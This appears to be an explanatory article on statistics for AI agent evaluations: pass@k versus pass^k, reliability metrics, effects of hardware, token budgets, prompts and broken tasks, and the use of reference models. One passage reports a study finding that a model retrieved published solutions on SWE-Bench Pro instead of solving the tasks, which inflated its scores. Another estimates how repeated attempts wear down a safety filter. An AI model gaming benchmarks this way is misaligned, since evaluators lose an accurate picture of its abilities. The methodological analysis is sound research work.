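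They tested it by ranking 11 models on mathematics competitions with 80 runs per problem, then checking how many runs each method needed before its ranking settled on the final one. On one competition, their method needed 44 runs on average and the best version of pass@k needed about 70. On another, they needed 27 and 49.

The comparison favours their method, however, because the final ranking was based on the average success rate, and Hariri and colleagues prove that their score always ranks models in the same order as that average. They therefore showed that pass@k is an inefficient way to estimate the success rate, but not whether a tester should want to know the success rate or pass@k. If one model solves every task half the time and another always solves half the tasks and never the rest, both have a success rate of 50%. Their pass@10 scores, 99.9% and 50%, reflect a real difference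 between the models.

The starting assumption can also distort the results when a model fails every run of many tasks. For o1 on Cybench, it gives each of the 22 unsolved challenges a success rate of 1 in 12, which raises the overall estimate from 35.5% to 37.9%. Extending the method to pass@10 would give o1 a 48% chance of solving each of those challenges at least once in ten more runs, which is implausible given that all 220 runs on them failed.

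Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, avoid this by estimating from the data how success rates vary across tasks. If a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on each task, the fitted distribution will lie mostly near 0 and 100%, and an unsolved task will get little credit. The same distribution gives pass@k for any k, including values larger than n, with a confidence interval. From five runs at each of 30 mathematics problems, they estimated pass@60 for 20 models, and every 95% interval contained the value calculated from 80 runs. The intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, partly because there were so few problems. Tironi and colleagues still recommend the ordinary formula when a tester has at least k runs. They tested their method on mathematics and science questions, and long hacking tasks may not follow the same pattern.

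## The case for counting only consistent success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe an airline's AI agent that approves a refund claim in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two. Its pass@5 on that claim is 100%, and its success rate is 60%. But customers don't get five attempts, and two people with identical claims could get opposite answers. For work like this, the airline needs to know the share of claims on which the agent succeeds in every attempt.

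### Requiring every run to succeed

The usual measure is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k runs at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Its estimate mirrors the one for pass@k. After c successes in n runs, it is the share of possible selections of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

The earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and the newer version finished it in 6 of 10. Their pass@3 scores, the estimated chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, are 71% and 97%. Their pass^3 scores, the estimated chance that all three succeed, are 0.8% and 16.7%, because 1 of the 120 possible selections of three runs contains no failure for the earlier version, compared with 20 for the newer one. The difference between the versions is therefore modest for an attacker who needs one success in three attempts, but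 twentyfold for someone who needs three successes in a row.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the measure for simulated customer service in shops and airlines. They reasoned that a programmer can use tests to find the one program that works, whereas a customer-service agent has to follow the rules in every conversation. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was 25%, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recalls. (That paper prints the 25% as "pass@8", which must be a slip, since pass@8 can never be lower than the success rate.)

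If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of succeeding at each task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The real figure was higher because the model was nearly certain to succeed at some tasks and unlikely to succeed at others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that pass^k is never below the average success rate raised to the power k, if runs of the same task are independent.

Two agents with very different pass^k scores can be equally likely to complete a series of unfamiliar tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds at 80% of tasks and always fails at the rest, while another succeeds 80% of the time at every task. Their pass^8 scores are 80% and 17%, but either agent has about a 17% chance of completing eight different tasks chosen at random. The consistent agent's advantage is that users can learn which tasks it fails and give those to someone else.

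### What pass@10 hid in the o1 report

US AISI and UK AISI reported that o1 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same pass@10, 60%, on three apprentice-level operating system tasks. A plain share of three tasks could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so either UK AISI weighted the tasks unequally or the report contains a mistake. The success rates, 60% for o1 and 13% for Sonnet, do fit three tasks, as 18 and 4 successes in 30 runs each. If both models solved two of the three tasks, o1's pass^3 was 47% to 49% and Sonnet's was below 1%.

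The results for Cybench are a better illustration because the report lists them challenge by challenge:

| Model | Solved at least once | Solved in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 18 | 13 |
| o1-preview | 14 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer) | 14 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older) | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 3 |

On this test, o1 led GPT-4o by 45% to 27.5% on pass@10 and by 32.5% to 7.5% on pass^10. GPT-4o solved most of the tasks within its ability only some of the time, yet it received full credit for them under the institutes' main measure. The choice of measure matters less for o1, whose pass^10 is only two points below its published success rate of 34.5%.

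### How consistent agents are in 2026

Agents now do far harder work, but many still often fail at tasks they can sometimes complete. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven models eight times on each of 45 financial audit worksheets. Claude Opus 5.5 met every applicable criterion in 69% of its runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 66%. Opus passed all eight runs on 20 worksheets (44%) and Fable on 14 (31%), so the gap between them was three points in success rate but 13 points in pass^8.

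*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the success rate to separate consistency from ability. The ratio is the chance that, after one success at a task, the next k − 1 runs at it also succeed. On the audit worksheets, this is 64% for Opus 5.5 and 47% for Fable 5.1. An accounting firm that saw Fable complete a worksheet correctly once should not assume that it would do so the next seven times.

Counting only consistent success can also reverse the ranking of two models. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 programming tasks. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks and Opus on 9. The researchers conclude that Opus suits users who can check several attempts, while Astra suits users who need the first attempt to be right.

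The counts of 15 and 9 are weak evidence for the second half of that conclusion. Both models were perfect on the same four tasks, which leaves 11 for Astra alone and 5 for Opus alone. McNemar's test, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses to compare consistent success, considers only those 16 tasks. Two equally consistent models would split them at least this unevenly about 21% of the time. The variation in scores across all 100 tasks is more convincing, because repeated runs of the same task had a standard deviation of 7 points for Astra and 14 for Opus.

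Decisions about which runs to count have a large effect on pass^k. If a task has four successes in five runs, and a tester replaces the failure with a successful run, the success rate rises from 80% to 100%, but pass^5 rises from 0 to 100%. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated 27 Opus runs that had reached a limit on steps or output, but apparently none of Astra's. To a user, an agent that runs out of steps has failed. Counting those runs as failures could have lowered Opus's result of 9 but not raised it.

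*BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026) leaves out pass@k because software engineers care more about whether an agent works when asked than about whether one of many retries succeeds. But Sun and Hansen repeat any run that produces no submission, including runs that never finish. Some of those runs failed because of infrastructure faults, which a tester should exclude, though others may have shown the kind of unreliability that their measure is meant to detect.

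The strongest models can be very consistent on tasks that are easy for them. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models five times on 467 tasks that involve calls to business software. The share of tasks solved at least once ranged only from 85% to 92%, while the share solved all five times (pass^5) ranged from 42% to 86%. Pass^5 was 2 to 4 points lower than the success rate for the frontier models and 26 points lower for GPT-5.4 mini. On this test, a cheap small model differs from an expensive one mainly in consistency, which a best-of-five score would not show.

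Other tests from late 2026 fall in between. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1% with one set of agent software. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks had at least one success in five runs, but only 12 of them had a success in every run. Keeping one run per task could not have separated those 12 from the 12 with mixed results.

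### Reliability beyond repeated success

Even a pass^k of 100% would not show how an agent behaves when a customer words the request differently, or how much damage it does when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, borrowed a broader idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. They divide it into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

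| Dimension | What its metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same types of action, use them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much success falls when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher on successes than on failures, and a score that combines the two |
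| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails at everything is therefore perfectly consistent, so the metric means little without the success rate. The metric also slightly overstates consistency when runs are few. With five runs, a task that the agent has a 50% chance of solving scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

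Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that were left after 24 with known errors were removed. The researchers also reworded each request five ways, changed the format of the data and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

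Over those two years, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and gave more accurate confidence ratings, but they were not much more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did worse when a request was simply reworded.

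The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% could still have a good average. This is sensible, but it means that a higher overall score doesn't show that an agent is safe to deploy. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their evidence. They used two benchmarks, one set of agent software for each, and a language model to judge rule-breaking. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which probably made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

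One objection is that reliability needs no separate measurement because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only as accuracy approaches 100%, and that current agents are far from that on realistic work. The other tests suggest that both sides are partly right. Frontier models had nearly closed the gap on APIFlow-Bench, where they succeeded at almost 90% of tasks, but not on the audit worksheets.

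### What the Princeton group asked NIST to change

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments by 31 March 2026 on draft guidance for testers, numbered AI 800-2. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), signed by Rabanser and three of his co-authors, drew on an earlier version of their study with 14 models. It notes that NIST's own framework for managing AI risk already treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthiness, and asks NIST to apply that to testing:

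- Name reliability as an aim of evaluation alongside capability, and favour benchmarks that allow repeated runs, altered inputs, confidence ratings and explicit rules for the agent.
- Treat repeated runs as a basic requirement instead of an optional setting, and test agents with reworded prompts, changed data formats and tool failures.
- Warn testers that wrong answer keys distort reliability scores, especially confidence ratings, more than they distort accuracy.
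- Report how results vary between runs of each task, and describe the worst outcomes as well as the average.
- Regard the release of transcripts as a condition for evaluating safety, since an agent can reach the right result after breaking a rule on the way.
- Do not present a single run as proof of reliable capability, and say whether a person will check the agent's work.

The request about repeated runs would change the most. The draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, which is correct for estimating a success rate. A tester who can afford 400 runs will usually learn more from running 400 tasks once than from running 40 tasks ten times. But one run per task provides no information about consistency, however many tasks there are. Running each of 200 tasks twice would cost the same and be enough to estimate pass^2, with only a small loss of precision on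 the success rate.

Testing under altered conditions is harder to justify for every evaluation, because each new condition requires its own set of runs. The comment's distinction between agents that assist a person and agents that act alone suggests a way to set priorities. An accuracy of 90% may be good enough for a coding assistant, because a programmer who reviews each suggestion can catch its mistakes, but it may not be good enough for an agent that edits a company's database overnight.

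### Whether a failed attempt costs anything

Supporters of pass@k and pass^k mostly have different users in mind. Pass@k suits someone who can recognise a success and loses little when an attempt fails, while pass^k suits someone who bears the consequences of every result.

| Use | Cost of a failed attempt | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker retries one system without being noticed | Computing time | pass@k, with a large k |
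| A programmer generates several drafts and tests them | Computing and waiting time | pass@k, with a small k |
| An agent pays bills or edits records unsupervised | Whatever harm the error does | pass^k, with the severity of failures |
| A safeguard faces repeated attempts to get past it | Possibly everything it protects | pass^k of the safeguard |

The first and last rows can describe the same event. If a filter blocks a dangerous request 99% of the time and attempts are independent, it has a 37% chance of blocking 100 attempts in a row, so the attacker's pass@100 is 63%. A developer who reports that a safeguard works 99% of the time is giving an average, which doesn't show how little protection remains against an attacker who keeps trying.

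However, an attacker who expects defenders to respond to the first failure needs a high success rate on the first attempt, as the airline does. A tester concerned about both misuse and autonomous operation needs both measures, because a model can become useful to attackers long before anyone should let it work alone.

For autonomous work, k should be the number of times the agent repeats a job before someone checks it. If an agent updates a set of accounts every day and an accountant reviews them weekly, the relevant figure is pass^7. An agent that succeeds at that job 95% of the time would have about a 70% chance of getting through a week without an error.

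### Noise, zeros and the 80% threshold

Pass^k is hard to estimate when k is close to the number of runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) takes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, calculates a pass^8 of 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%. A ten-run test can't produce that figure, because its only possible estimates of pass^8 are 0, 2.2%, 20% and 100%. Estimates from many such tests would average 17%, but any single estimate can be far off. Averaging over dozens of tasks, as Huang and colleagues did, makes the estimate much steadier.

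The noise can also make a model look more reliable than it is. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in all 12 of its runs, so its estimated pass^12 is 100%. But those results are compatible with a true success rate of 74%, which would make its pass^12 3%.

On hard tasks, pass^k may be zero for nearly every model. In one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero and the best had 11%. That score can't be used to rank those 11 agents or to tell whether a new version has improved. Pass^k is also a bad early warning of dangerous abilities, because it can be low even when a model often succeeds. A model that succeeds at a task half the time has a pass^10 of 0.1%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time has only 11%.

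Where tasks award partial credit, a tester could avoid the zeros by lowering the pass mark, but the choice of pass mark affects the ranking. *Claw-Eval* (2026) used a pass mark of 0.75 and then tried others. Raising it to 0.90 gave a rank correlation of 0.74 with the original order, so roughly one pair of models in eight switched order.

An 80% success threshold is a more practical compromise. AISI uses one for its cyber time horizon, and METR reports an 80% horizon alongside its main 50% one. Both fit a curve to results from many tasks, so they don't need many runs of each task, and 80% is closer than 50% to what someone would want before delegating a task. It is still a low standard for unsupervised work, since an agent that succeeds at a job 80% of the time completes it three times in a row only 51% of the time.

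At stricter thresholds, there is soon too little data to estimate a time horizon reliably. The curve that puts Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 1.2 hours gives it a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. That figure depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the model's performance. To find out which tasks a model completes 99% of the time, a tester would have to run it hundreds of times on tasks that it almost never fails.

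## The case that test conditions matter more than chance

For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on the same programming tasks under six different limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Success rates, pass@k, pass^k and their error bars all describe a model under one set of test conditions, so none of them could have shown this gap.

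Some evaluators conclude that error bars cover the smaller part of the uncertainty. Anthropic notes that simple confidence intervals on these tests already span 1 to 2 points, and that hardware effects add to this. It advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points until the tester has documented and matched the conditions. Jarmak (2026) reviews 164 scholarly works in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and claims more broadly that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system around the model.

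Collecting more data can make the false assurance worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong score. Suppose the test conditions lower the score by 3 points compared with the conditions a reader cares about. If the standard error is also 3 points, a 95% interval contains the score under the reader's conditions about 83% of the time. With four times as many independent results, the standard error halves and that figure drops to 48%. With sixteen times as many, it drops to 2%.

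### Hardware, time limits, servers and prompts

Anthropic's experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power, and Anthropic's servers stopped any run that exceeded it, even briefly. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of the results. Tripling the allowance cut that to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway. Chance alone would produce a difference in score at least as large 40% of the time (p = 0.40).

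As the allowance increased beyond triple, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The model could now install large software packages and run demanding tests. A strict limit favours a model that writes lean code, while a loose one favours a model that uses heavy tools well, so the limit partly determines which ability the test measures.

Time limits have a similar effect. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's own agent software than with the benchmark's standard software. Most of the gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as much time. The standard software was mainly slower, and a reader of the original scores could easily have mistaken that for a lack of ability in the model.

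Outside testers usually reach a model through a company's servers, which can introduce other errors. Epoch AI found providers that returned empty answers or cut them short, and one that ignored the setting for how much the model should reason. It also cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between two ways of connecting to its model. CAISI avoided outside providers by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and it reproduced two results published by the model's developer to check for configuration errors.

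CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without a prompt that the developer, Z.ai, had supplied. The prompt only prescribes a format: an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. Some of the drop may therefore have come from answers that the grader could not parse. CAISI reported 98.6 ± 0.8 for one of these tests, but the score would have been roughly 89% to 94% without the prompt.

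### AISI's study of token budgets

Token budgets used to matter less. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that most models stopped improving far below their token limits. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly from AISI, examined how far this still held. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with 5 to 30 million tokens per run. They also reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 hacking tasks and for five models on The Last Ones, which brought the total to 12 models.

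In the main experiment, each model did ten runs of each task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In five of the runs, the software reported whether each answer was correct, while in the other five it only acknowledged receiving it. When the conversation became too long, the software replaced older parts with a summary.

A single long run provides results for every smaller token budget. The researchers recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its final score, then calculated the average score at each budget. This assumes that a model with a tighter limit would have worked the same way until it was cut off.

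| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

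The two large averages hide big differences between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The gains also depend on which token budget is treated as usual. AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%. The study's 1.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench starts from 7.3 million tokens, the top of the published range, so it leaves out most of that improvement.

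Some of the gain comes from a change in the success measure. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model could not tell which one. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. The higher figure, like pass@k, is relevant only to users who can easily check an answer.

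Dividing a token budget among several runs can also change a model's score. Splitting the same number of tokens among ten separate runs and scoring them by pass@10 raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse this way than with one long run. A report that gives only the total budget therefore omits a test condition that can affect the result.

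On AISI's hacking tasks, the 80% time horizon of the leading models is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. This sevenfold difference is wider than METR's usual confidence interval. The larger budget also makes progress look faster, as the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper.

AISI adds that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. It says this finding comes from work it has not yet published, and it doesn't describe the method. If AISI compared five runs of each model, chance could explain much of the figure. When two models each have a 50% chance of solving a task, the newer one will have fewer successes in five runs about 38% of the time.

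### A minimum informative budget

A low score could mean that a model lacks an ability or that it ran out of tokens. To tell these apart, AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets". It plans to check whether a larger token budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. For instance, no model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so a failure at 10 million would have been little evidence that a model couldn't finish it.

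*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines a model's minimum sufficient budget as the smallest token budget at which, and above which, it always achieves at least 95% of its accuracy without a limit. The model tested needed only 256 tokens on two sets of routine mathematics problems. On harder competition problems its accuracy never settled, so no such budget existed.

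Deciding that a score has stopped rising is itself a statistical judgment. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as still rising if, over the last doubling of the budget, it gained at least 1 point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points over the doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs each, two late successes in 500 runs are enough to meet that threshold. On FrontierMath, one in 60 is enough. Because so few successes can change the result, a minimum informative budget would need its own error bar.

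*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes a full evaluation that takes five runs at each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. They found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens could distinguish successive generations of models. If that means 20 runs per task, the maximum falls from 250 million tokens per task to 20 million. The shorter runs are less useful for predicting which new tasks a model will solve, which is what a tester worried about dangerous abilities most wants to know.

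### Broken tasks and copied answers

Some errors come from the tasks themselves. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. In 16 of these, the instructions did not match what the grader checked. On one task, which involves writing a program that works in two languages, the success rate across all the models rose from 5% to 80% after the repair. On another, the rate fell from 53% to 37% because the repair removed a fault that had given credit for wrong answers.

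Individual scores moved by up to 12 points, but the ranking of the 19 combinations of model and agent software hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958, 95% interval 0.881 to 0.979). Faulty tasks tend to affect many models alike, so they distort rankings less than they distort decisions about whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

SWE-Bench Pro has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, while others accept incomplete solutions. Yet frontier models have solved as many as 80.3% of the tasks, according to their scores. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high.

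Copying may explain some of those passes. The benchmark takes its tasks from changes that programmers have already made to public software, so the answers are often online. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for the coding company Cursor, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, retrieved 63% of its successful solutions instead of working them out. A copied solution can pass even an unreasonably strict test, because the project's programmers wrote the test with that solution in mind.

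Jain then removed the project history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell by 20.7 points. Opus 4.6's score changed by less than a point. Some of the drop may reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation. On a related benchmark, the same restrictions cut Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent improvement depended on access to the project history and the internet.

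### How the sizes compare

The last column of the table below gives the largest possible standard error for a success rate on the number of tasks in each row, except in the mathematics row, which uses the standard errors CAISI reported.

| Condition changed | Test | Shift in score (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software, at the default time limit | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | About 20 | At most 5.3 |
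| Agent software | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | Up to 11 or 15, depending on the model | At most 2.2 |
| Access to published solutions | SWE-Bench Pro, 731 tasks | 14.1 for Opus 4.8 | At most 1.9 |
| Repairs to tasks and graders | Terminal-Bench, 89 tasks | Up to 12 | At most 5.3 |
| Token budget, 64,000 to 5 million | Humanity's Last Exam, 100 tasks | 11.9 | At most 5.0 |
| Developer's prompt | Three mathematics tests, 30 to 58 tasks | About 5 to 10 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
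| Memory and processor limits | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89 tasks | 6 | At most 5.3 |
| Five times the memory | SWE-bench, 227 tasks | 1.5 | At most 3.3 |
| Token budget, 16 to 30 million | SWE-Bench Pro, 100 tasks | 0.3 | At most 5.0 |

Most of the shifts are larger than the standard error, and several are much larger. But this comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of test conditions relative to chance error, because researchers tend to report the largest shifts they can find. For example, Anthropic's 6-point shift is the difference between its two most extreme settings. Scores differed by just under 2 points across the moderate settings.

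The comparison also depends on the type of chance error. These standard errors are for generalized accuracy, and benchmark accuracy varies less. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of just over 1.5 points between single runs of SWE-bench Verified, and most of the shifts in the table are larger than that. The case for worrying about test conditions first is therefore strong for benchmark accuracy and for large tests, but on a test of 40 hacking challenges, the choice of challenges may matter as much as any condition the tester sets.

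### Varying the conditions or stating them

A statistician can reply that measuring the effect of a condition requires measuring chance error too. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and got scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the prompt and temperature stayed the same. Anthropic likewise needed a significance test to find that tripling the memory made no clear difference.

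One way to deal with conditions is to vary them and include the variation in the interval. If a tester runs the whole test under m set-ups, and S is the variance between set-ups, the formula for the variance of the score gains a third term:

variance of the score = B ÷ N + W ÷ (N × r) + S ÷ m

Suppose the tasks and runs alone give a standard error of 3 points, and scores vary across set-ups with a standard deviation of 4 points. The total standard error is √(9 + 16), or 5 points, with one set-up, and √(9 + 16/4), or about 3.6 points, when averaging over four. A tester who uses only one set-up cannot estimate the variation between set-ups from the results, which is why ordinary error bars leave it out.

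This works when the set-ups resemble a random sample, as different prompt wordings, servers or times of day might. It can also cover graders. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists a framework that assesses the reliability of language-model graders while answering the main research question. Averaging makes little sense for token budgets, because the average of a score at 1 million tokens and one at 50 million doesn't describe any particular user's results. A curve of scores across budgets is more useful.

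The alternative is to fix the conditions and state them. *CT0* (2026) does this for Cybench, allowing one attempt, at most five steps and no extended reasoning. It argues that a score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". When the conditions are fixed, an ordinary confidence interval is correct, but only for a claim about those conditions. Many developers don't report their conditions in enough detail for this. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of the 61 published sources they checked gave no token limit.

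For an invented model tested on 100 tasks, with one run per task in each set-up, a report might print one of the following:

| Approach | What the report prints | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and stated | 62% (95% interval 52 to 71) with 5 million tokens, two hours and named agent software | How well the model does on similar tasks under those conditions |
| Curve over budget | 41% (32 to 51) at 1 million tokens, 55% (45 to 64) at 2 million, 62% (52 to 71) at 5 million, still rising | What users with different resources could achieve, and that 62% is not the model's limit |
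| Range over set-ups | 56% to 66% across four set-ups, each with an interval of about 10 points either side | How much the score depends on choices that the tester could reasonably have made differently |

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, from a joint exercise by government institutes, plots success rates over a range of simulated token budgets with a shaded 95% interval. For one model on Cybench, a much larger budget raised the success rate only negligibly. A flat curve like this is worth publishing because it shows that a shortage of tokens did not cause the low score.

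Results can also depend on whether the budget is set in tokens or time. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), one agent used 24.6% fewer output tokens than a model answering directly but took 49.6% longer, so a token limit would favour the agent and a time limit the direct approach. Time limits can also change which tasks look hardest. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write training tasks for other models, raised its limit from 45 minutes to 180. One model's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, and the order of its results on the three groups of tasks changed.

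Neither approach works for outright faults. Averaging over a broken grader and a working one makes the score less accurate, and stating that a third of the tasks are broken leaves the reader to guess the correct score. The tester has to repair or remove the broken tasks, rerun the test, and calculate a new error bar for the remaining tasks.

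## The case for judging a model against reference models

When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench, some scores moved by up to 12 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. A faulty task or a strict time limit tends to lower every model's score, so much of the error cancels when a tester compares two models. This is the best argument for putting a familiar model through the same test as a new one and printing both scores. A score of 45% on a set of hacking challenges means little to most readers on its own, but it means more when they can see that a model available to the public for months scored 35%.

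### What a reference model is for

Evaluators can use a reference model to show what people already have access to, to check that the test works, or to rank another model against it. Ranking needs the most careful comparison.

In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI used reference models mainly to judge what o1 would add to the models already available. Three of the reference models had been public for months, so their real-world effects gave some idea of what a slightly better model might do. This reasoning requires only a rough comparison, though it has limits, since misuse can go unnoticed and a small gain in score can be enough to make a model useful to an attacker.

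The institutes declined to rank the models. They wrote that their results "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities", for two reasons:

- Agent software can suit one model better than another for reasons unrelated to ability. The testers had adjusted their prompts and error handling to o1, and nobody knows how much the same effort would have helped the other models.
- Users can often get better results by spending more on extra calls to a model, so a fair comparison has to control for cost. The institutes mostly fixed the number of attempts and messages instead, allowing 100 messages per attempt on Cybench. O1 reasons at length before it replies, so 100 of its messages generally cost more than 100 of GPT-4o's.

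Even so, the summary puts o1's 45% on Cybench next to "35% for the best reference model", and many readers will take that as a ranking.

The same report shows how a reference model can reveal a problem with a test. On the easiest of the British challenges, o1's pass@10 was 79%, which would have looked good on its own, but the best reference model reached 90%. A newer model that does worse than an older one on easy tasks may be having trouble with the test software, and the early version of o1 did have trouble calling tools. Chance could also explain the gap.

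For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI instead reproduced the developer's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in its own servers and settings. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, so this check would not catch a fault in the tools that an agent needs for hacking or programming.

### Choosing the references

The o1 report identifies each reference model by its release date and exact service name, which is necessary because two of them are called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other two are o1-preview and GPT-4o. All four are closed models, so their developers can later restrict or withdraw them. Comparison with an open-weight model would have shown which capabilities will stay publicly available.

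In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. It compared the performance of the best American model with that of DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models. It compared V3.1's cost with that of an American model that performed about as well and cost 35% less on average. The announcement does not name that model. Both comparisons are reasonable, but neither shows that a single American model was both better and cheaper, which a reader could easily conclude.

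In their joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI compare Kimi K3 with the average for a group of models. They report that Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while "the most cyber-capable models" did so on an average of 20. They do not name those models or say how many there were. Adding a weaker model to the group would lower the average and make Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier.

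CAISI chose a cost reference for DeepSeek V4 Pro by rule. It removed every American model that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI lists these prices per million tokens:

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input, read from a cache | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

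DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. Agent tasks favour DeepSeek, while reading one long new document favours GPT-5.4 mini. This is because an agent rereads its conversation at every step, so most of its input is repeated.

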